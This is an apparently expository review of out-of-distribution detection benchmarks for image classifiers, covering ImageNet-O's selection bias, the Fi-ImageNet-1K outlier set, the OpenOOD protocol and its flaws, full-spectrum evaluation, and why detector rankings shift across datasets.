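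Values below 50% in the last column mean that the scores tend to rank a drawing of a known object as more likely to be an outlier than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer scores do this more than MSP. This could be because ImageNet-R is less similar to the training data, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky divided both datasets into 100 groups by visual distance from ImageNet-1K, measured with a separate network. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R images better than images of new classes.

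Some of this sensitivity exists even without training. A network with random weights hasn't learned any classes, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. In five such networks, the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was near 50%, but the scores tended to mark blurred photographs as outliers and noisy ones as in-distribution.

These experiments are strong evidence that newer scores depend on an image's appearance as well as its content, but weaker evidence that the scores can't improve the detection of new classes. The 13 networks were all convolutional, and each score used its original authors' settings. This may partly explain ReAct's poor average, since ReAct beat MSP on both outlier groups in Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests.

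### Images chosen to fool one network

ImageNet-O is biased because it contains only images to which a ResNet-50 assigned high confidence, and cleaning can't remove this bias. Suppose networks A and B each accept 10% of a large pool of outliers, but mostly different images. In a dataset made only of the images that A accepts, A has an FPR95 of 100%, while B's may be far lower. Likewise, a dataset built from the mistakes of MSP favours any score that makes different mistakes.

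The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this account. ImageNet-O was the second-hardest of 14 existing outlier sets for a ResNet-50 when the sets were ranked by the lowest FPR95 from any of the 21 scores. It ranked between fifth and eighth for the seven other networks.

Selecting images for high confidence also tends to bring in contaminated ones, because a network should be confident when an image shows a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues found, for example, that pickles overlap with the known class "cucumber". But ImageNet-O is still used, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes it as a valuable benchmark.

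### Outliers inside the ImageNet validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1K, from the ImageNet validation set, which most tests treat as purely ID. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. It marked 474 of these as outside ImageNet-1K and 2,123 as uncertain.

Two trained annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images. For each one, they had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of known classes that might fit. An image counted as an outlier only if no known object was visible and the annotators could name a specific class outside ImageNet-1K. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

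The process confirmed 655 images as outliers. Another 962 showed known classes, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet-1K, 197 contained a known object. Careful human annotators can evidently disagree about what counts as an outlier.

The 655 images depict 522 different things, and 58% show animals. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. The other mistakes are less subtle and include a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

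The next table compares Fi-ImageNet-1K with NINCO on eight backbones. "Best" means the lowest FPR95 from any of the 21 scores.

| Backbone | Fi-ImageNet-1K: MSP | Fi-ImageNet-1K: best | NINCO: best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.3% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 26.3% |
| ViT-B | 78.3% | 69.0% | 24.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 68.7% | 29.3% |
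| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 67.8% | 17.0% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 16.9% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 18.1% |

Stronger networks have improved results much more on NINCO than on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Replacing the ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the best FPR95 by 42.5 points on the first and 15.2 points on the second. None of 22 additional classifiers did better than 64.4%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the detection score that did best on the test images. The gap between the datasets is far too large to result from the small number of images.

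Fi-ImageNet-1K looks less exceptional by AUROC. EVA02-L reaches 84.2% on it and 83.3% on the full ImageNet-1K-OOD, an older dataset. However, about a third of the images in ImageNet-1K-OOD show known classes, and EVA02-L's AUROC rises to 91.3% on a cleaned sample of that dataset.

Remaining contamination is unlikely to explain the high error rates on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. When these models were given the outliers' correct names along with those of the known classes, they accepted only 13.8% of the outliers on average, and the best accepted 6.0%. No real system would have such a list, but the result suggests that the new labels are mostly right and that the images show enough to identify the objects.

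### Do labelling errors represent real outliers?

Some images slipped into ImageNet by mistake, such as one of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that was labeled as an electric ray. Such images have clear advantages as test data. They went through the same collection process as the ID images, which leaves a detector few shortcuts based on their source. People made the initial mistakes, so the selection is less tied to a particular network or score than ImageNet-O's. These images may also be typical outliers for a system that sorts web search results by topic.

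Most systems also receive outliers that nobody would confuse with a known class, and ImageNet's human checks presumably removed most of these. The error rate on the images that passed is therefore higher than it would be on a general mixture of outliers. If one outlier in ten were as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1K and the rest resembled NINCO, EVA02-L would have an FPR95 of about 22%, with the same score used on both kinds. NINCO isn't a random sample of real outliers either. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose its classes to be varied and challenging, and they note that nobody can sample at random from everything a system might encounter.

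ImageNet's training images may contain such mistakes too. If the rate is the same as in the validation set, more than 15,000 of the 1.2 million training images show something outside the 1,000 classes but carry a known label. A network trained on fish labelled as electric rays may have learned to accept them. A similar fish in the test set is still outside the known classes, but the network may accept it partly because of those training labels.

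Both benchmarks also exclude ambiguous images. This makes the labels more reliable, but a deployed system can't skip images like these. In the Fi-ImageNet-1K project, trained annotators were unable to classify 980 images, more than the 655 they confirmed as outliers.

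## How does OpenOOD standardise the comparison?

Even with clean outlier images, two papers aren't comparable if they use different ones. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the datasets used by more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from major conferences. Several papers used images with known defects. Some authors had also trained or tuned their methods on the outliers they later tested on, which makes results look better than they would be on unfamiliar outliers.

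Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD in 2022 to make evaluations more consistent. They complained that some researchers reported only the datasets on which their methods did well, and that even papers using the same datasets processed the images differently. OpenOOD therefore fixes the datasets and supplies code that runs every method on them in the same way.

### The protocol in version 1.5

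Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks, named after their ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing power. Each benchmark has a near and a far group of test outliers.

Zhang and colleagues also provide outliers for tuning and, in most cases, for training. These outliers must not share classes with the test outliers.

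| ID dataset | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes unrelated to CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |

The training outliers are for methods that train the network on examples of outliers, so post-hoc scores don't need them. ImageNet-1K has none because images that don't overlap with its test outliers are hard to find.

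Testing a post-hoc score such as ReAct on CIFAR-10 takes four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with fixed settings. Repeat this to get three networks.
2. Try several caps for ReAct on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 1,000 validation outliers, and keep the cap with the highest AUROC.
3. Score the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the six sets of test outliers, and calculate the AUROC for each set.
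4. Average the AUROC over the two near sets and over the four far sets, then report the mean and standard deviation over the three networks.

The code can run the search in step 2 automatically, but according to OpenOOD's instructions, this option is off by default. Two people who run the same code may therefore use different settings unless both turn on the automatic search.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues downloaded trained networks from torchvision, a software library, and used 5,000 validation images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They didn't repeat the training, so these results have no standard deviations.

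### What version 1 got wrong

The first version of OpenOOD covered 35 methods and nine benchmarks, including tests for defects in industrial products. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once because they had limited computing power, which they acknowledged as a weakness.

A more serious problem affected methods that train on outliers. When CIFAR was the ID dataset, these methods were given the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, although Tiny ImageNet was also one of the near-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap silently turned detection into a trivial classification task.

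The results in version 1 were surprisingly poor, given that the training and test outliers shared classes. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about sample outliers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% in version 1.5, which used separate classes for training and testing. One likely reason is that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes, so the network also learned to be uncertain about known classes. Yang and colleagues noted that some of these images were not OOD and that most of the methods weren't tuned for such data. Their tentative finding that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary therefore came from a faulty test.

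The new figure may also overstate performance, for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers are similar to the training ones, and the 597 training classes resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, even though the two sets don't overlap.

Version 1.5 also replaced the near group for ImageNet-1K. With a ResNet-50, KNN scored 80.8% and MSP 69.3% on the old group, but on the new one KNN scored 71.1% and MSP 76.0%. The old group included ImageNet-O, whose images were hard specifically for MSP on a ResNet-50, and this must have contributed to the reversal. OpenOOD results are therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

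### The main results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. The table gives the best AUROC in each category.

| | Post-hoc scores | Training without outliers | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.6% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.5% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 81.1% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.7% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 78.2% | 76.5% | Not tested |
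| ImageNet-1K, far | 95.7% | 92.2% | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that change the training do best on small datasets and that post-hoc scores do best on ImageNet-1K. The advantage of changing the training is clearest for CIFAR-10. But on the near group for CIFAR-100, the maximum logit slightly beat every training method that didn't use outliers.

The comparison on ImageNet-1K also favours post-hoc scores in two ways. It includes 19 of them but only seven training methods, so the best post-hoc result is more likely to be high by luck. For training methods without a published ImageNet network, Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing network for 30 epochs instead of training one from scratch. They suggest that these methods may need larger networks or longer training.

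The two approaches can also work together. AugMix trains a network on altered copies of its images, and combining it with ASH raised the AUROC for near outliers on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the study. Progress has still been slower on near outliers than on far ones.

### Full-spectrum detection

The standard benchmarks use ordinary photographs as ID test images. The full-spectrum benchmarks, available for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, add images of known classes with a covariate shift and count them as ID too. The outliers stay the same. For ImageNet-1K, the additional images come from three sources:

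- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. OpenOOD uses a random sample of 10,000 images.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of known classes in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs from a later attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection process.

The near-OOD AUROC of most methods falls by more than 10 points in this setting. The next table shows four of them. SHE is a post-hoc score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, and MOS is a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups.

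| | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two. AUROC is an average over ID images, so the full-spectrum value is a weighted average of the AUROC for the 45,000 ordinary images and the AUROC for the 50,000 shifted ones. For MSP, the shifted images must have an AUROC of

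(95,000 × 60.8% − 45,000 × 76.0%) / 50,000 = 47%.

MSP therefore scores a near outlier above a shifted image of a known class slightly more often than the reverse. The result also depends heavily on style changes, because ImageNet-R supplies 60% of the shifted images.

### Should shifted images count as known?

The idea comes from *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), by three members of the OpenOOD team. They argue that a good model should generalise to new conditions, so a test conflicts with a basic aim of machine learning if it ignores shifted images or counts them as outliers. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. If a detector flags that image as an outlier, the system may withhold a correct label.

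The main objection to the full-spectrum test is that it often labels shifted images as ID wrongly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish detecting new classes, where every shifted image of a known class counts as ID, from detecting failures, where only correctly classified images do. If the classifier labels a blurred dog as a cat, a detector that rejects the image prevents a mistake, but the full-spectrum test counts the rejection as an error.

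In OpenOOD's results, the ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum mixture, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. Accepting all the shifted images would let through nearly two wrong labels for every correct one.

The full-spectrum test is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector prevents errors. It is more useful when the system has to respond differently to new classes, for instance by asking someone to name them. A detector that sends that person many drawings of familiar objects would waste their time, even if the classifier had mislabelled every drawing.

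### PyTorch-OOD

PyTorch-OOD, a Python library from 2022, is the closest alternative that Zhang and colleagues discuss. By their count, it had 19 methods in May 2023, compared with 40 in OpenOOD. They criticise it for still including ImageNet-O and the flawed resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet.

They also object that detectors score higher on its tests for flagging ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C images. Flagging those images would lower a detector's result in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, so detectors can rank in opposite orders on the two tools even if neither tool has a bug. The criticism of the datasets is well supported, but how to treat shifted images depends partly on the benchmark's purpose. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing tool and is more than three years old.

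### The leaderboard and later use

OpenOOD's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a table for each of the four standard and two full-spectrum benchmarks. As of January 2026, its only news item was the June 2023 launch.

Researchers can submit their own results to OpenOOD. In *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard*, the GitHub user rmagesh148 (2024) asked the maintainers to add a method called CombOOD. The maintainers requested a file of results and said that contributing the code was optional. They then noticed that the results came from version 1 and asked for new ones. The maintainers evidently check which version of the benchmark a submission used, but nothing in the exchange suggests that they rerun the method.

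By June 2026, Yang and colleagues' repository supported more than 60 methods, although version 1.5 was still the latest release. A second version was planned, which would add tasks such as object detection and language processing. The maintainers had also added a fourth source of shifted images, ImageNet-ES, to the full-spectrum benchmark for ImageNet-1K, so the test images can change without a change in version number.

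Researchers still use the protocol. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows it in using separate validation outliers and the same numbers of ID validation images. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) compared their method with 34 others in OpenOOD. The method trains a network to rank the classes in a consistent order and flags inputs that break this order.

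Methods compared on a shared benchmark can still differ in how their networks were trained, as the RankOOD comparison shows. Its AUROC figures for MSP, KNN and other baselines match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places, so they appear to be copies. Those baselines used CIFAR networks trained for 100 epochs, but Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their RankOOD networks for 500, so some of the difference in AUROC could come from longer training. Retraining the baseline networks for 500 epochs would show whether it does.

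### Are the validation outliers too helpful?

OpenOOD's rule keeps the test classes out of tuning, but the validation and test outliers can still come from the same dataset. Tiny ImageNet supplies validation outliers for CIFAR and is also a near-OOD test set, and OpenImage-O is used for both validation and testing with ImageNet-1K. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) uses a stricter protocol that tunes on one outlier dataset and tests on another, ideally with no similarity between them.

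Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector can gain from having seen the outlier dataset it is tested on. They fitted each detector twice, once with half the images from the test dataset and once with images from other outlier datasets only. They tested both versions on the other half of the test dataset. If the first version does better, it has learned to recognise that dataset. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet-1K networks and six CIFAR-100 network designs.

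| What is fitted to outliers | ImageNet-1K: same dataset | ImageNet-1K: other datasets | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 weights | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| One weight per feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

With one weight per feature, the CIFAR-100 detector looks excellent on the dataset it was fitted to, but on unfamiliar datasets it does worse than a score with no fitted parameters. Testing it on new images from the dataset it was fitted to wouldn't reveal the problem.

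Lee and Kang also tested OpenOOD's usual practice of choosing a single constant on the designated validation outliers, and found no inflation on either benchmark. This is reassuring for scores like ReAct, which have one main setting, but less so for RankOOD, for which Denipitiyage and colleagues used validation data to fit a separate weight for each position in the class ranking. Lee and Kang didn't test fitting more parameters on OpenOOD's validation outliers, so the size of any inflation there is unknown.

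Even when it doesn't inflate results, the choice of validation outliers can affect which method ranks first. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. The FPR95 on the same test outliers varied enough to change the detectors' order. OpenOOD avoids disagreements by giving everyone the same validation set, but a different method might have ranked first with another equally reasonable set.

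A developer may also have no suitable outliers for tuning. Mondal and colleagues propose making them from the training data:

1. Leave out some of the known classes and train a new network on the rest. Repeat this with different classes left out.
2. Choose the detector settings that best recognise the left-out classes, on average over these networks.
3. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

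For detectors with many settings, this worked better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered ID images, and for those with few, it worked about equally well. But it requires training several more classifiers, which on ImageNet would remove much of the convenience of a post-hoc score.

### A fixed target

The ImageNet-1K results come from few networks. The main table uses one ResNet-50, and Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller selection of scores on two transformers. Torchvision also has more than one set of weights for ResNet-50. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, report that torchvision's later networks classify ID images more accurately but are much worse at OOD detection. OpenOOD's example code loads the older weights, so a researcher who switches to the newer ones can't fairly compare the results with the published table.

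According to *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, pretrained networks may already have seen images similar to the test outliers, which would inflate their results.

Finally, the test outliers are public, and most haven't changed since 2023. Even with separate validation data, researchers can try many ideas, look at the test results and publish only the best one. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good variants of a score, and chance shifts each result independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best result will be about 0.6 points too high, even if the researcher tuned every variant correctly. Testing on new outliers, collected after the method was finished, would show that this gain isn't real.

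## Why does the best method change with the pair of datasets?

A shared protocol makes results comparable, but Zhang and colleagues found no method that came first on all of OpenOOD's benchmarks. A smaller study in 2021 reached a similar conclusion about the best-known scores of the time and included two toy examples that show how the order of two scores can reverse.

### Three scores on sixteen dataset pairs

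Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 dataset pairs. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and used these datasets as outliers for one another. They also took outliers from TinyImageNet, LSUN, CelebA (celebrity faces) and STL-10. They skipped pairs that share many classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same.

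The main comparison used fixed settings for ODIN and Mahalanobis because it did not allow tuning on outliers. Tajwar and colleagues then repeated the experiment twice, once with a tenth of the training images and once with settings tuned on outliers. The table counts the dataset pairs on which one score had a higher AUROC than the other.

| Pairs won, out of 16 | All training data | A tenth of the data | All data, tuned | A tenth, tuned |
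|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

With all the training data, MSP beat Mahalanobis only when CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and the outliers came from CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Mahalanobis led by 89.7% to 86.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, but MSP led by 78.1% to 75.3% when the two datasets swapped roles.

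The number of wins doesn't show how large they were. ODIN beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs, but its average AUROC over all of them was only 0.1 points higher, because it lost by 6.7 points when a CIFAR-10 network had to detect CelebA faces. Six of the pairs used the ODIN paper's resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images, so resizing artifacts may have decided some of the wins.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline with less data to its covariance matrix. A ResNet-34 has 512 features in its penultimate layer, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images when a tenth of CIFAR-10 is used. To support this explanation, they tested a distance score that needs no covariance matrix. It averages the squared distances from an input to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average. This score beat Mahalanobis on 4 pairs with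 all the data and on 10 with a tenth of it.

The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the networks also became much less accurate, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%. Mahalanobis also won by large margins on two of its three remaining pairs, both with SVHN as the outliers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 89.7%, compared with 55.5% for ODIN. ODIN won three of the five CIFAR-10 pairs in this setting, but Mahalanobis had the higher average, 78.2% against 74.4%.

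Tuning on outliers improved both ODIN and Mahalanobis but didn't settle which was better. With all the training data, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 81.2% to 96.2%, above Mahalanobis at 94.3%. These figures are optimistic because Tajwar and colleagues tried up to 44 combinations of settings on each pair and kept the best result. Tuned ODIN still scored below MSP on two pairs, which shouldn't happen under this procedure because one of the combinations makes ODIN identical to MSP. The figures may come from different training runs.

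### How geometry reverses the order

Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy datasets of points in a plane, each with two known classes that a linear classifier separates perfectly. One score is the classifier's MSP, which rises with distance from the boundary between the classes. The other is the negative of the distance to the nearest training point.

In toy dataset 1, the known classes are compact clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2). The outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5), on the same diagonal line and beyond the second class. In toy dataset 2, the outliers cluster around (0, 0), between the known classes. One class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8) with a radius of 2.5. The other is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) with the same radius, plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8).

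The distances in the next table follow from these coordinates if the boundary runs midway between the classes.

| | Distance to boundary | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1: known classes | About 5.7 | Usually below 0.5 |
| Dataset 1: outliers | About 17.7 | About 12 |
| Dataset 2: known classes | About 5 or more | A few tenths for stray points, at least 1.0 for ring points |
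| Dataset 2: outliers | About 3.8 | About 1 |

In dataset 1, the outliers are three times as far from the boundary as the known points, so the classifier is more confident about every outlier than about any known point, which gives MSP an AUROC of 0%. The outliers are also far from all the training data, so the distance score has an AUROC of 100%.

In dataset 2, the outliers are closest to the boundary, so MSP gets an AUROC of 100%. The distance score gets only 32.5%, because a test point on a ring is often farther from the training data than an outlier is. Half the known points are used for training and the rest for testing, and neighbouring points on the rings are more than one unit apart, while the outliers have the stray points nearby.

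The 32.5% AUROC comes from one distance rule. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances to each class's training points and took the smaller average, the AUROC rose to 100%, because a few stray points no longer mattered. When they averaged over both classes, it fell to 0%, because the outliers lie between the two. Dataset 2 therefore doesn't show that distance scores generally fail near the boundary.

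Some reversals are unavoidable even for a fixed network. AUROC is the average, over all outliers, of the share of ID images that score higher. If we average this share over the ID images instead, it is about 50% under any score. So if scores A and B order the ID images differently, A must rank some of them lower than B does and others higher. Outliers that get the same scores as the first group under both A and B give A the higher AUROC, and outliers that match the second group give B the higher AUROC. Only experiments can show how often realistic outlier sets differ in this way.

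### Rank changes in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues report near-OOD results for 19 post-hoc methods on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and the rankings differ greatly between the two. The table shows where some of these methods rank by AUROC. TempScale is a version of MSP that divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax.

| | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
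|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| ViM | 3 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| TempScale | 4 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| MSP | 5 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| ReAct | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| ASH | 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

KNN falls from 1st on CIFAR-10 to 15th on ImageNet-1K, while ASH rises from 16th to 1st. The rank correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations below don't appear in the paper but are calculated from its printed AUROC values. The last column leaves out four methods with near-OOD AUROCs below 62% on ImageNet-1K.

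| Rankings compared | What differs | All 19 methods | 15 stronger methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 near and ImageNet-1K near | ID data, outliers, network design | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 near and ImageNet-200 near | ID data, outliers | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-200 near and ImageNet-1K near | Number of classes, network design | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet-1K near and far | Outliers only | 0.42 | −0.17 |

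Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K agree only a little, and most of that agreement comes from weak methods that do badly on both. A CIFAR-10 result would not have helped anyone choose among the 15 stronger methods for ImageNet-1K.

The network also changes, from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so the datasets may not explain the whole difference. But in the last row, the network and the ID images stay the same, and the ranking still changes a great deal. ASH and ReAct keep the top two places, but most of the other stronger methods move up or down. For example, ViM rises from 14th to 3rd, and MSP falls from 7th to 15th. Grouping these outlier sets by difficulty may exaggerate the contrast.

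### The number of classes

One explanation is that some scores, such as MSP, cope worse than others with a long list of similar classes.

*MOS* (2021), which introduced a training method of the same name that groups the classes, increased the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000 while keeping the total at 35,000 training images, so the number of images per class fell from 700 to 35. With Places as the outliers, MSP's FPR95 rose by 73.5 points, from 14.5% to 88.0%, while that of MOS rose by only 38.7 points. With iNaturalist as the outliers, MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.7 points when the total was fixed and by 42.3 points when the number of images per class was fixed, so the shortage of images explains only part of the worse detection.

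The Mahalanobis score's performance appears to drop even more. In OpenOOD's results, its near-OOD AUROC is 84.2% on CIFAR-10 but 58.7% on CIFAR-100, while MSP's falls by less than eight points. But CIFAR-100 again has fewer training images per class.

CLIP gives cleaner evidence because researchers can change its list of classes without retraining it. It can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP with random subsets of the ImageNet classes. As the list grew, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM, a softmax score for CLIP.

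The number of classes therefore matters, but it can't be the main reason for all the rank changes. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share outliers, and their method rankings agree fairly well although ImageNet-1K has five times as many classes. The rankings change much more between near and far outliers on ImageNet-1K, where the number of classes is fixed.

### Where the outliers lie

The toy datasets suggest instead that each score responds to one kind of difference between datasets, and that the kind present varies with the outlier set. De la Jara and colleagues developed this explanation for CLIP. They distinguish the level of an image's logits (the size of the largest one) from their sharpness (how far the largest one exceeds the average).

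MCM applies softmax to the logits after dividing them by a temperature *T*. With *K* classes and a large *T*,

MCM ≈ 1/*K* + (largest logit − average logit) / (*KT*).

Like any softmax score, MCM depends only on the differences between logits, so it measures how much the top logit stands out, not how high the logits are overall. The maximum logit measures only how high the top logit is, regardless of the other classes. Energy mostly follows the average logit in this setting.

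De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores on 17 ID datasets with one frozen CLIP model. The table gives the FPR95 for four of them. NegLabel compares an image with the class names and with thousands of unrelated words from the dictionary WordNet, and gives a low score if the unrelated words fit better. The averages leave out one dataset that overlapped with its own outliers.

| ID dataset | MCM | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
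|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 56% | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

NegLabel is the best of the seven scores on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100. The rank correlation between the two datasets across all seven scores is −0.57. On CUB-200, level separates the birds from the outliers almost perfectly, but MCM discards level. On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is more informative than level. MCM fails on satellite images because they match none of their class names sharply.

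An experiment by De la Jara and colleagues supports this account. They added level and sharpness to several existing scores and accepted an image only if it looked typical on all of them. Among five scores that use only the class names, the gap in average FPR95 between the best and the worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. Adding random noise to MCM in the same way made it perform worse, so having more checks doesn't by itself explain the gain.

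However, the changes in rank may be overstated. Most of the ID datasets faced the same pool of ImageNet outliers, and apart from excluding one dataset, De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove images of known classes from it. Some apparent failures could therefore be correct decisions.

Ordinary classifiers show a related pattern. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted outlier sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space, rather than by detector performance. They ranked 22 scores in each evaluation and used statistical tests to find which were indistinguishable from the best. On VGG-13, an older image network, energy and the maximum logit led most often for near outliers. For far outliers, the leaders were mainly scores that use the position of the features relative to class averages or decision boundaries, but the leading scores were different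 on a transformer.

Even near and far outliers are broad categories. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on 14 existing outlier sets, seven scores had the lowest FPR95 on at least one set. Contamination may explain some of this variety, since 11 of the sets contain images of known classes. On the three sets built to exclude such images, only two scores ranked first.

### Methods built around one benchmark

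Researchers may also shape a method to suit the datasets they test it on. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. NegLabel fits this explanation. It takes its unrelated words from WordNet, which is also the source of ImageNet's classes. For other ID datasets, about 90% of the words it selects are the same as for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, using these words lowers the FPR95 by 14 points on ImageNet-1K but raises it by 38 points on MNIST.

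The explanation works less well for ASH. Djurisic and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet-1K, although they used other networks and mostly far outliers. A badly chosen setting is also unlikely to be the cause, because OpenOOD can tune a method separately for each benchmark. ASH still had a near-OOD AUROC of only 75.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6% for the plain energy score.

The evidence for this explanation is generally circumstantial. None of these studies tested it directly, which would mean giving several teams the same idea for a score, having each team develop it on a different benchmark, and then comparing the resulting scores on all the benchmarks.

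### Scores that stay near the top

A few scores do well repeatedly, so the rankings aren't random. The relative Mahalanobis score and TempScale are among the top four for near outliers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, and both are within a point of the best post-hoc score on CIFAR-100. Someone expecting near outliers would have lost little by choosing either. But they rank 14th and 13th for far outliers on ImageNet-1K, where ASH scores more than eight points higher than either.

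Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to a common length, is another strong candidate. It had the lowest FPR95 on 6 of the 14 outlier sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested with EVA02-L. By AUROC, either it or ViM came first on 11 of the 14, so judging by FPR95 alone exaggerates how often the winner changes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that Mahalanobis++ won more often than any other method on ImageNet, in 34% of tests, but it rarely reached the top group on their smaller datasets.

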